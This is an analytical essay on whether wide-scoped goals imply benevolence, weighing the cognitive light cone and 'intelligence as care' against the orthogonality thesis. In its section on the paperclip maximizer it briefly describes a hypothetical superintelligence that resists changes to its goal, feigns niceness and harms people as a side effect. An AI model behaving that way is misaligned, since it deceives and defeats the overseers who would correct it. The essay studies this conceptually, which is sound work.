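# Do Wide Goals Imply Benevolent Care? Intelligence as Care and the Orthogonality Thesis

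## What are the cognitive light cone and the orthogonality thesis, and why are they thought to conflict?

The orthogonality thesis, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle go with almost any ultimate goal, so a brilliant mind might want something kind, cruel or pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis this usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposed the cognitive light cone in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* as a way to compare very different minds, such as a tick's and a person's, by the extent in space and time of the largest goals each can pursue. Levin and a group that included scholars of Buddhism later argued from this measure that intelligence and compassion grow together. Their paper, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues,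 2022), sums up the proposal as "intelligence as care". If they are right, a vast intelligence with no regard for anyone looks impossible, and the orthogonality thesis looks false.

### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything that acts to bring about some states of the world rather than others. Its final goals are what it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues as means. Suppose a woman takes a bus across town to sit with her brother in hospital. Catching the bus is an instrumental goal, since she would take a taxi if the bus broke down. Sitting with him may be instrumental too, if she thinks company will help him recover. She wants his recovery for its own sake, so it is a final goal. Now suppose instead that her only final goal is to stay in his will, and that she makes the same visits with the same skill. Someone who watched only the visits could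 not tell which final goal she had.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* refers to an agent's "final goals", meaning its ultimate objectives, rather than a machine's "ethics", because "ethics" suggests a human sort of mind. Levin's use of "goal" assumes even less. He takes it from control engineering, where a system has a goal if feedback keeps moving it towards a particular state. A thermostat, for example, keeps checking the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and turns it off when the reading matches the setting. This doesn't require awareness, and Levin makes almost no claims about consciousness. He finds goals of this kind in living tissue. When experimenters put the facial organs of tadpoles in abnormal positions, the eyes and jaws moved along paths they never take in ordinary development, and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face.

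### The cognitive light cone

If goals are this widespread, we can ask how large any system's goals get. Levin defines an agent's cognitive boundary as enclosing the most distant events in space and time that the agent can measure and tries to regulate. He describes it as "a surface indicating what things this system can possibly care about".

In Levin's diagram, time runs up the page and the agent sits in the middle, at the present moment. Past events lie below it, as far back as its memory extends, and future events lie above it, as far ahead as it can anticipate. The horizontal axis combines all three dimensions of space, so distance from the centre line represents distance from the agent. The outline usually resembles a spinning top, widest at the present and narrowing in both directions, because memory and prediction become less reliable the further they extend. The name alludes to relativity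 theory, in which an event's light cone contains the events that a signal no faster than light could connect to it. The likeness is loose, because a physicist's cone widens with distance from the present while this one narrows, and Levin leaves the parallel for others to explore.

In Levin's account, a tick has a tiny region. It senses and acts on what is right next to it, remembers very little and anticipates almost nothing. A dog's region extends far into the past but only slightly into the future, and nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Human memory goes back roughly a hundred years, and people plan decades ahead. They sometimes try to change things on the scale of the planet, and some worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

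The region can also change within one lifetime. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals with their neighbours and work together to maintain whole organs over decades. In Levin's account, when a cell loses that contact and becomes cancerous, its goals shrink to the cell itself and to a time horizon so short that its activity may kill the body it lives in within a year.

The diagram has no numerical scale. Levin calls it semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before anyone can readily apply it to animals or AI. It also does not rank minds in a single order. One agent might reach far in time but hardly at all in space, and another the reverse, and Levin accepts that the spectrum of agents is not a simple line. This is a problem for anyone who claims that intelligence grows with the cone, because they need a way to tell which of two differently shaped cones is bigger.

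Levin sets no upper limit on the size of a cognitive light cone. He wonders in passing whether the Buddhist idea of "Buddha-hood" describes one so large that a being could be directly concerned with the individual welfare of a vast number of others. The 2022 paper develops this idea into a theory.

### Physical and care light cones

Doctor and colleagues begin by changing the definition so that the boundary marks the scale of an agent's possible goals, as distinct from what the agent can sense or affect. They distinguish two regions. The physical light cone contains the states that the agent can reach from its present state, along with the past states that could have influenced it. The care light cone contains the states that the agent cares about. The two only partly overlap. A person can long to be reconciled with a friend who has died, a state she cares about but cannot reach, and she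 can be indifferent to many things that she could easily do.

They illustrate this with chess. Each point in the space is a board position. The physical light cone holds the positions that legal moves can reach from the current one, and the care light cone holds those that the player aims for or considers, such as a checkmate. A player who still hopes for a ladder mate (in which rooks or a queen drive the king to the edge of the board) after losing her rooks and her queen cares about something she cannot reach. A weak player leaves many reachable positions outside her care because she cannot see that many moves ahead. A perfect player, who saw every possibility, would have a care light cone that covered every possible board.

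Care in this example depends as much on how far a player can calculate as on what she wants, so the new definition has not fully replaced the old one. Later in the paper, Doctor and colleagues again describe the cone as the sphere that an agent can measure and attempt to modify. A wide cone requires competence under the older definition, but a sufficiently ambitious wish might be enough under the newer one.

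In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who has vowed to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. *Duḥkha*, usually translated as "suffering", is the pervasive dissatisfaction that keeps beings craving and acting. Doctor and colleagues translate it as "stress", by which they mean the gap between a system's current state and the state it works towards. They can therefore use the same word for a bacterium's lack of sugar and a person's despair.

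They then draw diagrams for a tick, a human and a person who has just taken the bodhisattva vow. The new bodhisattva's physical cone stays human in size, because taking the vow does not extend anyone's physical reach. The care cone fills the whole diagram, because the vow covers every being at every place and time. Elsewhere in the paper they write that goals cease to exist once a care cone extends over all possible states, which would seem to leave the bodhisattva without any. Perhaps the small physical cone inside the infinite one resolves this, since they insist that a diagram of a newly committed bodhisattva needs both.

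### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximizer

Bostrom uses a narrower idea of intelligence. He means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental rationality, the ability to find and carry out means to whatever ends one has. He writes that intelligence in this sense and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". If intelligence and final goals were the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point on it would stand for an agent that could exist.

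Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the richer sense some philosophers use, in which certain desires are irrational however skilfully one pursues them. His thesis leaves open whether such desires exist.

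The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what kinds of minds are possible, and doesn't address how likely they are. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies it to the whole space of possible mind designs: for any given goal, at least one agent in that space has it. The thesis can still hold if some designs cannot have certain goals. He adds a strong form, which says that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that it faces no difficulty in pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The case for both forms rests largely on the idea that working out how to get something is a different task from wanting it.

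The orthogonality thesis runs against a common expectation, because skill at reasoning from ends to means does not guarantee wisdom or benevolence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that people tend to assume these qualities come with intelligence, since that is how they think of intelligent humans.

The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal is to have more paperclips exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence that turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and that resists any attempt to change its goal. It harms people without malice, because they are in its way or made of useful material. It might do scientific research, or pretend for a while to be nice, if that led to more paperclips in the end, much as the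 woman on the bus might bring flowers for the sake of the will. The community wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list, and says that people have drawn different lessons from the story. Many readers took it to be about people who give a machine the wrong goal, as Bostrom's programmers do by mistake. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on an end that looks arbitrary to humans. In both versions the machine is extremely intelligent and indifferent to everyone.

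### The apparent conflict

The 2022 paper by Doctor and colleagues seems to conflict with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They write that what an agent can possibly care about "is a central determinant of its degree of ...". They argue that when an agent makes relieving others' stress a primary goal, it widens its cognitive boundary and becomes more intelligent, and they describe the size of the cone as tightly linking intelligence with compassion. On the strongest reading, a vast intelligence must care on a vast scale, and care that wide would include everyone's welfare, so a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist.

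Only the full-strength version, that every agent above some level of intelligence must have regard for others, contradicts the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent bodhisattva would not be a counterexample, because the thesis allows compassionate final goals. Bostrom himself finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose overriding aim is to serve humanity. Yudkowsky's example of the kind of view the thesis denies is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

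It is hard to say whether Doctor and colleagues mean to assert the "must", because the body of their paper mentions neither the orthogonality thesis nor Bostrom. They come closest to discussing either when they distinguish their proposal, though only "to some extent", from the view that intelligence is mainly a matter of steering causes towards goals fixed in advance, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

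Other papers are blunter. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the 2022 paper to propose that AI systems should have "boundless care", and concludes that "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis by name. It argues that evolved intelligence comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that stories which assume intelligence is completely separate from values are therefore highly unrealistic. This is plausible as an observation about organisms, but an intelligence can have many values without any of them being benevolent. A tick's perception, for example, serves the tick's needs and does nothing for its hosts.

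The paperclip maximizer is the sharpest test because its goals are so wide. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to maximize the number of paperclips "in its future lightcone", meaning the physicist's light cone, which covers everything the machine could ever influence. An agent's goal scope is the region of space and time whose states affect how well its goal is met. This machine's goal scope includes every star it could reach, for as long as there is matter left to convert. On Levin's diagram, its goals would cover far more space and time than any human's, but it would still have no regard for anyone.

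One possible conclusion is that the orthogonality thesis is false. Pursuing goals on that scale may bring concern for others with it, in which case the machine Bostrom describes could not exist, or could not be as capable as he supposes. Anyone who takes this view has to say where the machine would fail.

The 2022 paper may instead have redefined intelligence. If "intelligent" now partly means "compassionate", then the paperclip maximizer is unintelligent by definition, but it can still plan better than humans can. Bostrom's claim would still hold for planning ability, whatever that ability is called.

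The word "care" is open to a charge of equivocation because it has two meanings. Care as striving means spending effort to bring about a state, whatever that state is, as a chess player does to reach checkmate. Someone can also care about a being by wanting it to fare well for its own sake, which is care as concern. An argument might show that great intelligence requires a great deal of striving without showing that it requires any concern.

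## How does the argument run from larger goals to concern for others?

Doctor and colleagues do not lay their argument out as a proof. Most of it stands in a few dense paragraphs of their introduction, and the rest comes with their discussion of the bodhisattva vow. In order, and in their own terms, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Stress is the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state. The drive to reduce stress keeps the system spending energy.
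2. Care is "concern for stress relief".
3. Intelligence is the degree of an agent's capacity to identify and seek that relief.
4. An agent's cognitive boundary is the scale of what it can possibly care about, meaning the range of states that cause it stress and that it will exert effort to change. That scale is a central determinant of how intelligent the agent is.
5. An agent that makes the relief of others' stress a primary goal necessarily widens its cognitive boundary.
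6. So compassion raises intelligence.

### What the premises claim

The definitions in premises 1 to 3 are deliberately unusual. Doctor and colleagues write that words such as "stress", "care" and "self" take on new meanings where biology, computer science and Buddhism meet, so they supply a glossary. Besides discomfort, stress includes conflict between the goals of a system's parts, and the optimal state can itself change. A woman training for a marathon is under stress in this sense because she cannot yet run the distance, and also because her legs need rest while her training plan calls for another run. If she finishes the race and decides to run a faster one, there is again a gap between her current state and the optimal one.

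The definition also extends to computer programs. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a loss function measures how far the program's output is from the right answer, and training reduces that distance. Doctor and colleagues see a strong analogy between this distance and stress in living things. On their view, a program that labels a cat as a dog has something like stress, whether or not it feels anything.

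Under premise 3, intelligence is a matter of finding and relieving stress, and having more stress to relieve does not by itself make an agent more intelligent. A watchmaker who cared only about watches, and who could find and fix any fault in one, would count as very intelligent. Premise 4 ties intelligence to the range of things an agent cares about. Its definition of the cognitive boundary is only a stipulation, but its further claim that a wider boundary makes for more intelligence does not follow from premise 3. The phrase "a central determinant" leaves room for other determinants, and Doctor and colleagues give no rule for weighing the scale of an agent's cares against its skill.

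Whether the word "necessarily" in premise 5 is justified depends on how one measures an agent's boundary. If the boundary is the set of states that cause her stress, it never shrinks when she takes on other beings' troubles, and it grows if any of them are new to her. But the cognitive light cone measures extent in space and time, which need not increase when the set gains members. Suppose an astronomer has spent her career on a plan to deflect an asteroid due in two hundred years, and now begins to worry about her neighbour's bad knee. She has become more compassionate, but her cone is the same size as before. The premise also requires that she keep her old concerns when she takes on new ones. If she gives up astronomy to look after her neighbour, her cone probably shrinks.

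The premises also leave the agent's motive unclear. Under premise 1, every agent has a drive to reduce stress, but the agent in premise 5 takes on more of it. Doctor and colleagues recognize this and describe a circle in which a wider cone brings more sophisticated intelligence, which brings more demanding problems, so growing intelligence never leads to lasting peace. Someone who only wanted less stress might do better to avoid those problems. They answer that an agent can adopt the goal of enlarging its own goals, and that a person who takes the bodhisattva vow gladly accepts endless work. This explains the motive of people who have already decided to care, but not why intelligence alone would lead anyone else to take on the work.

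### Sensors that come to face outwards

Doctor and colleagues propose that an agent needs very little new machinery to go from relieving its own stress to relieving the stress of others. Living things stay alive through homeostatic loops, which keep some quantity near a set value, as a thermostat does. These loops are modular, so one part can change while the rest stay the same. The sensors normally measure the agent's own states. If they expand to take in information about others' states, the machinery that relieved the agent's own stress can begin to relieve someone else's.

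A thermostat connected to a thermometer and the radiators in the flat next door, for example, will keep the neighbour warm by the same process that kept its owner warm. But if the dial is set to five degrees, the heating will stay off until the neighbour's flat has cooled to five degrees, however miserable he is. The loop's effect on him depends on its target as well as its sensor. An outward-facing sensor provides information about others' states but doesn't set the target. Premise 5 concerns an agent that has made relieving others' stress a primary goal, so its target already reflects what would be good for them.

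The paper's most detailed biological example comes from cells. Neighbouring cells can join through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium can spread to its neighbour. Calcium carries no label showing where it came from, so the second cell cannot distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own. Once many cells are joined this way, none can hide information from the others or harm a neighbour without suffering the effects within seconds, so cooperation becomes much easier than conflict. As a group, the cells can also pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as growing the right number of fingers on a hand.

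Doctor and colleagues note that the joined cells are no less selfish than before, but the self they work for is larger. This makes them an awkward model for compassion, because a cell's neighbour is now part of the same self. The example also doesn't extend to concern for other bodies, since joined cells maintain the body they belong to and their connection gives them no stake in anyone else's.

Separate agents have to rely on signals. Doctor and colleagues describe how one system can offload its frustration onto another by sending a signal. If the two have an established protocol, the signal drives the receiver to act in a way that relieves the sender's stress. They think such protocols could be foundations for artificial "Bodhisattva agents", and they give the everyday use of AI as an example, since a person's instructions convert her stress into something that drives the machine. The effect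 of a signal depends heavily on the protocol. For example, a hungry chick's call sends its parent to find food, but it also helps a hawk find the nest.

For agents that model one another, the glossary adds another link to the argument. It defines a self as an illusory construct that an agent's perceptual systems build. An agent models other selves with the same machinery it uses to model its own, and Doctor and colleagues infer that the mechanisms that make it relieve its own stress can extend to theirs. It is harder to say whether an agent that recognized its own self as an illusion would have to extend them. The answer depends on the Buddhist doctrine that no single, lasting self owns anyone's experiences.

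### From a finite cone to an infinite one

The bodhisattva vow is the most extreme case of the outward turn. Doctor and colleagues imagine a person about to take it whose concerns are already enormous. She may have explored distant galaxies to prepare for space travel many generations from now, or developed programmes for ecosystems across the globe. Her cone is still finite because each of these projects is limited in space and time.

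The vow has no such limits, since it covers every being at every place and time. Doctor and colleagues also treat an open-ended pledge to understand the past as implicit in the vow, because anyone who wants to influence the present and future skilfully needs to know about the past. By "simply committing", they write, the person taking the vow expands her sphere of measurement and activity from finite to infinite.

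They add that she is unlikely to notice any such change at the ceremony, and that her life will go on in many ways as before. The vow's effect on her intelligence is therefore not obvious. Buddhist tradition calls this first expression of universal care "the root of omniscience", and Doctor and colleagues think the light cone explains why. The vow makes her care limitless in time and space, and on their scheme "care translates into intelligence". Taken literally, this would make her infinitely intelligent as soon as she takes the vow.

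On a more plausible reading, which fits their talk of a positive feedback loop, the vow starts a process in which someone committed to helping every being keeps meeting problems she cannot yet solve, and so has to keep learning. They argue for this from the light-cone model and Buddhist texts, without measurements of people who have taken the vow. Any learning that follows could also be explained more simply. The vow includes an explicit promise to pursue knowledge of all things, and a person who promised that might well learn a great deal, whatever her reason for promising it.

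### From care to scope, and from scope to care

The bodhisattva's vow illustrates that if an agent cares for all beings, its goals have a very wide scope. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to establish the converse, that if an agent's goals have a very wide scope, it cares for all beings. People can easily confuse the two claims because a bodhisattva has both universal care and wide goals, but either claim could be true without the other. For example, a doctor responsible for every patient in a hospital has work on every ward, but so does a painter hired to repaint the building, who can do the job perfectly without knowing whether anyone inside is ill.

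The claim that caring for all beings requires wide goals is close to a truism. If someone wants every being to fare well, how fully her goal is met depends on how each of them is doing, so its scope must include wherever they are. An agent with goals as narrow as a tick's therefore cannot care for all beings as a bodhisattva does. But having wide goals doesn't determine what an agent cares about, because a goal can depend on the state of a distant planet in many different ways. The paperclip maximizer's goal depends only on how many paperclips are there.

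Most of the premises don't favour either claim. The definitions of stress, care and intelligence apply to any state an agent might work towards. Under premise 4, a wider range of cares counts towards an agent's intelligence, whatever the cares are about. Only premise 5 mentions other beings. It begins with an agent that has taken on their stress and ends with a wider boundary, so it supports the claim from care to scope. The conclusion runs in the same direction. If compassion raises intelligence, it is one way to become more intelligent, but there may be others, so an agent might be very intelligent without being compassionate.

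Doctor and colleagues come closest to linking wider goals to care when they describe a feedback loop. They write that as an agent recognises agency outside itself and brings others' states into its own stress-reducing loops, its intelligence and practical compassion both increase, over evolution and over a single life. They also say that advanced intelligence includes the ability to recognise other agents, and therefore their stress, and to try to relieve it. An intelligent agent has good reason to notice other agents, since they can affect almost anything it wants to do. Trying to relieve their stress is a further step, and Doctor and colleagues give no separate argument for it. If that step is part of the definition of advanced intelligence, an agent that notices people's distress and ignores it is not advanced, but it may be just as good at getting what it wants.

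Elsewhere Doctor and colleagues treat the size of an agent's cares and their direction as separate matters. In their conclusion, they write of both enlarging the capacity to care and turning it outward. In their discussion of ethics, they recommend that people create only beings with a "large, outward-facing compassion capacity". The word "outward-facing" would be redundant if a large capacity always faced outwards. They also propose that people decide what they owe to an unfamiliar being, and what relationship they can have with it, by examining how much care it shows or could show for those around it. This examination would be unnecessary if people could infer that care from the being's intelligence.

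One of their diagrams seems to include an exception. It shows three imaginary profiles of care, one of which belongs to "the chauvinist", who uses a one-sided story about the deep past to settle most questions about the future. His cares extend far in time, but they probably don't include everyone.

### The agent that vows only to know everything

Doctor and colleagues argue that care expands intelligence, then ask whether the pursuit of intelligence, or knowledge, also entails an expansion of care. They imagine an agent that pledges only to know everything there is to know throughout time and space.

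They conclude that such an agent seems less impressive than a bodhisattva. Their reason depends on the older definition of the cone as the sphere that an agent "can measure and attempt to modify". Care drives an agent to do both. The pursuit of knowledge for its own sake drives it to measure but includes no explicit drive to modify anything, so it might suffer from a "potentially self-defeating passivity". They then hypothesize that revolutionary cognitive developments, such as those leading to superintelligence, require care. An article for general readers on the website Buddhistdoor gives a blunter version of the argument, in which knowledge is empty unless it makes a concrete difference.

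The knowledge-seeker's supposed passivity is doubtful. An agent that wanted to know everything would have to build telescopes and particle accelerators, power them, store its results and keep itself running. All of this would modify the world as a means to knowing about it. Doctor and colleagues accept such means for the bodhisattva, since they count studying the past as implicit in the vow because helping requires it. But they look for an explicit drive to modify things in the knowledge-seeker and do not consider what its goal implies. By the same standard, the knowledge-seeker's pledge would also contain an open-ended commitment to rebuild as much of the universe as its research required.

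Even if Doctor and colleagues are right to rank the bodhisattva above the knowledge-seeker, the ranking does not establish the converse, that wide goals imply care. They ask whether the unlimited pursuit of knowledge entails care, but the agent they describe pursues knowledge without limit and cares for no one. They place it below the bodhisattva because it lacks a drive to change things, but such a drive need not be kind. A knowledge-seeker that also wanted to carve every fact it learned into the surface of the moon would measure and modify on a grand scale and still have no interest in anyone's welfare. They also compare the bodhisattva with a universal tyrant and with Māra, a demon of Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent all beings from awakening. Those cases are harder for them because neither figure is passive.

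### How strongly others state the link

Later writers have drawn claims of very different strength from the proposal. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues make the boldest in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025). Another version of that paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, contains the line that scaling intelligence and scaling compassion "become synonymous". If that were literally true, nobody could make an AI more intelligent without making it more compassionate. Alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems goals that fit human values, would then have little left to do.

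The rest of the paper is hard to reconcile with that. Laukkonen and colleagues define boundless care as unconditional, impartial care for the flourishing of all beings. It is one of four principles they want developers to build into an AI's way of understanding the world, alongside mindfulness, emptiness (the recognition that goals and beliefs are only approximate and depend on context) and non-duality (the loosening of strict boundaries between self and other). They also warn that highly capable AIs might seek power, and often do, and that a system that reasons step by step can still produce "cleverly harmful" output if its overarching drives are wrong. The line about synonyms makes more sense as a description of systems that already have the four principles than as a law about intelligence in general.

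Laukkonen and colleagues come closer to a general law in a footnote, where they draw on Buddhist wisdom to predict that an AI would put every agent's well-being first, without being made to, once it grasped how far agents depend on one another. It would see their well-being as continuous with its own and as necessary for its own goals. If their well-being is necessary for its goals, the AI has a reason to look after others as a means, but only as long as it depends on them. The experiment does not test this prediction, because Laukkonen and colleagues prompted an existing model to reflect on the principles and did not compare systems of different intelligence.

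Pezzulo and Levin (2026) are much more careful in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They begin by defining intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. It places no condition on what the goal is. They write that the light cone captures the size of the things an agent "functionally cares about", and they present functional care as a starting point for building valence (finding things good or bad) and motivation at higher levels. In one example, a bacterium tracks the sugar in its surroundings, while a person can bake a cake or work to stabilise global food prices over the coming century. Stabilising food prices is a vastly larger goal than tracking sugar, but whether it is also kind depends on the person's motive, since a grain trader might want stable prices as much as a famine-relief worker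 does.

Pezzulo and Levin also extend the cone beyond space and time. They add the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of means it can use, the structure of the problems it faces, and the outcomes or other entities within its "radius of care". These dimensions are related, they write, but "do not necessarily co-vary", so an organism can be strong on some and limited on others. For example, a honey bee may navigate over a relatively large area but have little grasp of the past or future. Their scheme also allows for a similarly uneven agent that reaches across the galaxy but cares only for itself.

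They mention a feedback between intelligence and the radius of care, but one of the main causes they give for expanding cones is rivalry. If a neighbouring organism becomes stronger, faster or more efficient, others have to improve to compete. An organism that affects or is affected by others at larger scales needs new skills to predict and respond to them. Under these conditions, an animal may learn to track a rival closely because the rival is dangerous.

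Levin's less formal remarks also fit the weaker view. On the website of Tufts University, where he works, he encourages people to engineer themselves, and one suggestion is to "commit to enlarging your cognitive light cone of compassion and care". People would have less reason to commit to this if it happened by itself as they became more intelligent.

In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, which is Levin's approach to recognising minds whatever they are made of, he is franker about what can go wrong. Some people are alarmed at the idea of releasing very intelligent agents into the world. He replies that parents already do this, and that some children go on to do amazing things and others horrible things. He thinks advanced AI could become a serious problem for humanity, though he would blame people's refusal to learn how to relate to unfamiliar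 minds. He also wants a science for predicting the goals of new kinds of beings, which he says people do not really have yet. That science would be much less urgent if a mind with wide enough goals could be relied on to be kind.

In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose*, Levin agrees with Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit AI group EleutherAI, that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately in synthetic minds. Consciousness is not compassion, but two of his other remarks bear more directly on compassion. He imagines a cyborg in court with sixty IQ points more than anyone else in the room, and suggests that people might hold it more responsible because it should have known better. That judgment would make sense only if its extra intelligence had not kept it from doing wrong. On his account, humans can have goals that span the planet and outlast their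 own lives, yet he also says that they readily shut others out over ridiculous differences and tell themselves that outsiders do not suffer as they do.

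## Does "care" mean the same thing throughout the argument?

An argument can fail even when its premises are true, if a word changes meaning between them. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" is used in two senses. The argument from wide goals to concern for others risks the same mistake. Its premises are about what systems work towards, while the conclusion that would trouble a defender of the orthogonality thesis is about kindness. Whether the argument is valid depends on how Doctor and colleagues, and related writers, use the words "care" and "stress".

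### What an agent can care about and what it does care about

Levin's 2024 *Noema* essay, *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, defines the cognitive light cone as the scale of the largest goal one "could possibly pursue". This definition describes a capacity. A retired general might still be able to plan a campaign across two continents but now attend only to his roses. His cone spans both continents if it measures the goals he could pursue, but covers only his garden if it measures the goals he does pursue.

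Doctor and colleagues switch between these two measures, once within a single sentence. They describe the cognitive boundary as the scale of the things an agent can possibly care about, then add in brackets that the states that cause it stress and effort define that scale. But an agent already cares about the states that cause it stress and effort. Elsewhere they propose representing any agent by the biggest goals it is capable of pursuing, and in the next sentence they ask what it actively spends energy on. The general would have to give a different answer for each. A later phrase, "willing and able to spend energy", combines the two measures.

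Their argument depends on capacity in one place and commitment in another. Capacity is the better guide to intelligence, since the general did not become less intelligent when he took up gardening. But the bodhisattva vow changes a person's commitments without giving her new abilities on the day she takes it, so a measure of capacity alone would show no change at first. Doctor and colleagues nevertheless treat her care as infinite from that day. If they measured only commitment, however, the cone would be a poor guide to intelligence, because a person of very modest abilities can quickly commit himself to the good of the whole universe.

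The gap between the capacity to care and actually caring matters most for a superintelligence, which might be able to care about everyone yet care about no one. When Levin suggested in 2019 that Buddha-hood might be an enormous cone, he described a being "capable of" direct concern for a myriad of others, which leaves open whether it would feel any. His *Noema* essay suggests that people do not use their full capacity. He thinks they fear there isn't enough love to go around, and so "hoard" their "compassion and concern".

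A person may also be able to care about each of many beings without being able to care about all of them at once. Any story in a newspaper might move a reader to tears, but nobody can respond that way to every story. In 2019 Levin remarked that humans have limited mental energy for caring about things and making decisions. If a cone includes everything a person could care about, it probably includes much more than she could care about at once.

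### Striving and concern

Even if we set capacity aside and consider only what agents do care about, the word still has two meanings. A mind map in Doctor and colleagues' paper defines care as "the capacity to exert energy and effort toward preferred states". It connects care in biology with the loops that keep a living thing's internal conditions steady; in AI with objective functions, which score how well a program is doing; and in Buddhism with concern for the welfare and progress of all sentient beings. The definition fits the first two fields well. It covers the Buddhist case too, but only because another being's welfare is one of the states a being might prefer, and another being's misery could be one as well.

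Philosophers who write about caring usually say that it takes more than effort. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Harry Frankfurt argued that a person who cares about something stands to lose if it goes badly and to gain if it goes well, and that this attachment outlasts passing wants. In later work he added that she does not want her desire for it to fade. A thermostat has no such attachment to the temperature of a room. But people can care in this way about almost anything, including a stamp collection, so caring in Frankfurt's sense does not require kindness.

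Frankfurt treated love as a special kind of caring, which he described in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) as a disinterested concern for the good of the beloved, with no further purpose. He also thought that a person who loves someone cannot accept a substitute, however similar, which makes love an awkward model for the bodhisattva's equal care for everyone. The argument depends only on the disinterested concern for another's good.

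Stephen Darwall gave an account of care as concern in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On his view, what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. The object of this kind of care is the person herself, as well as the state she is in. Suppose two neighbours want an old man to recover from pneumonia. One wants it for the old man's sake. The other is obsessed with keeping the town's average lifespan as high as possible, and the old man's death would lower it. Only the first neighbour cares about him in this sense.

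*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) gives a richer account of care. It builds on the work of Nel Noddings and Patricia Benner, who regard care as a basic human orientation rather than a mere feeling. It describes caring as being drawn into involvement with other people and the world, making commitments under uncertainty, and looking after shared concerns together. Care in this sense is even further from a feedback loop than concern is. But establishing even care as concern would be a significant result for the argument from wide goals.

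The 2022 paper uses "care" to mean both concern and striving. Doctor and colleagues mean concern when they describe a bodhisattva's "affectionate care" and responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings. They mean striving when they treat the question of what an engineered organism cares about as the same as what it spends energy trying to achieve. In their conclusion, they link intelligence to compassion "in the sense of practical concern", which they earlier explained as being "willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control" things. Read strictly, that makes compassion a matter of monitoring and control, so the governor of a well-run prison would count as very compassionate.

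*Building Bodhisattvas*, a Buddhistdoor feature from the research centre behind the 2022 paper, goes further and states, "Ignoring stress is itself a form of caring about it". This makes sense if "care" means any response that stress produces. But then a man who hears his neighbour sobbing through the wall and turns up the radio would be caring about her stress, and few people would call that compassion.

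The *Noema* essay also uses both senses. Levin's advice to enlarge one's cone of compassion and care appears there too, shortly before he defines the cone by the size of a person's largest possible goal. He points out that daily pain from an accidental injury makes it needlessly hard to enlarge one's cone. That is true of goals of any kind, benevolent or not. Pain can ruin someone's plans without making her less kind, and if a doctor cured it, she might use her new energy to organise famine relief or to start a war.

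The shift is easiest to see in *Engineering Compassion*, a guest post by the systems designer Ty Sullberg for a newsletter on Buddhism and AI. Sullberg adopts the 2022 definitions, in which care is only concern for the relief of stress. He notes that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, measures something analogous to stress, the gap between a network's predictions and reality. Later he writes that large language models broke an old pattern because their capability arose without the developmental scaffolding of care. But backpropagation trains those models too, so their training involved something like care, in his original sense, from the start. What he finds missing must therefore be concern.

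### Six cells and three goals

A small example can separate the size of an agent's goals from their content. Two possible worlds, A and B, each have two places and three moments in time, which make six cells. Each cell has a number of paperclips and a welfare level, which is higher when the people there are better off. In World A, every cell has ten paperclips and a welfare level of 0. In World B, every cell has one paperclip and a welfare level of 5.

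The clip-counter ranks these worlds by their number of paperclips, the benevolent agent by their total welfare, and the malevolent agent by the negative of that total.

| | World A | World B | Preferred world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-counter | 60 | 6 | A |
| Benevolent agent | 0 | 30 | B |
| Malevolent agent | 0 | −30 | A |

Every cell matters to every agent. One more paperclip in any cell raises the clip-counter's score by one. One more unit of welfare in any cell raises the benevolent agent's score by one and lowers the malevolent agent's score by one. All three goals therefore have exactly the same scope, and on a diagram of space and time they would fill the same region. Yet only the benevolent agent prefers World B, where people fare better. (Adding up welfare is a crude stand-in for concern, since Darwall's second neighbour might do the same, but it at least points the right way.)

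The result also holds for worlds with more than six cells and for goals whose scores aren't sums. Let *U(w)* be the score that a goal gives to a world *w*, with higher scores for worlds that meet the goal better. A cell is in the goal's scope if there are two worlds that differ only in that cell and have different scores. Reversing the goal changes each world's score to −*U(w)*. Two worlds have different scores after the reversal exactly when they did before, so the same cells are in scope. This applies equally to a goal that covers the whole universe for all time.

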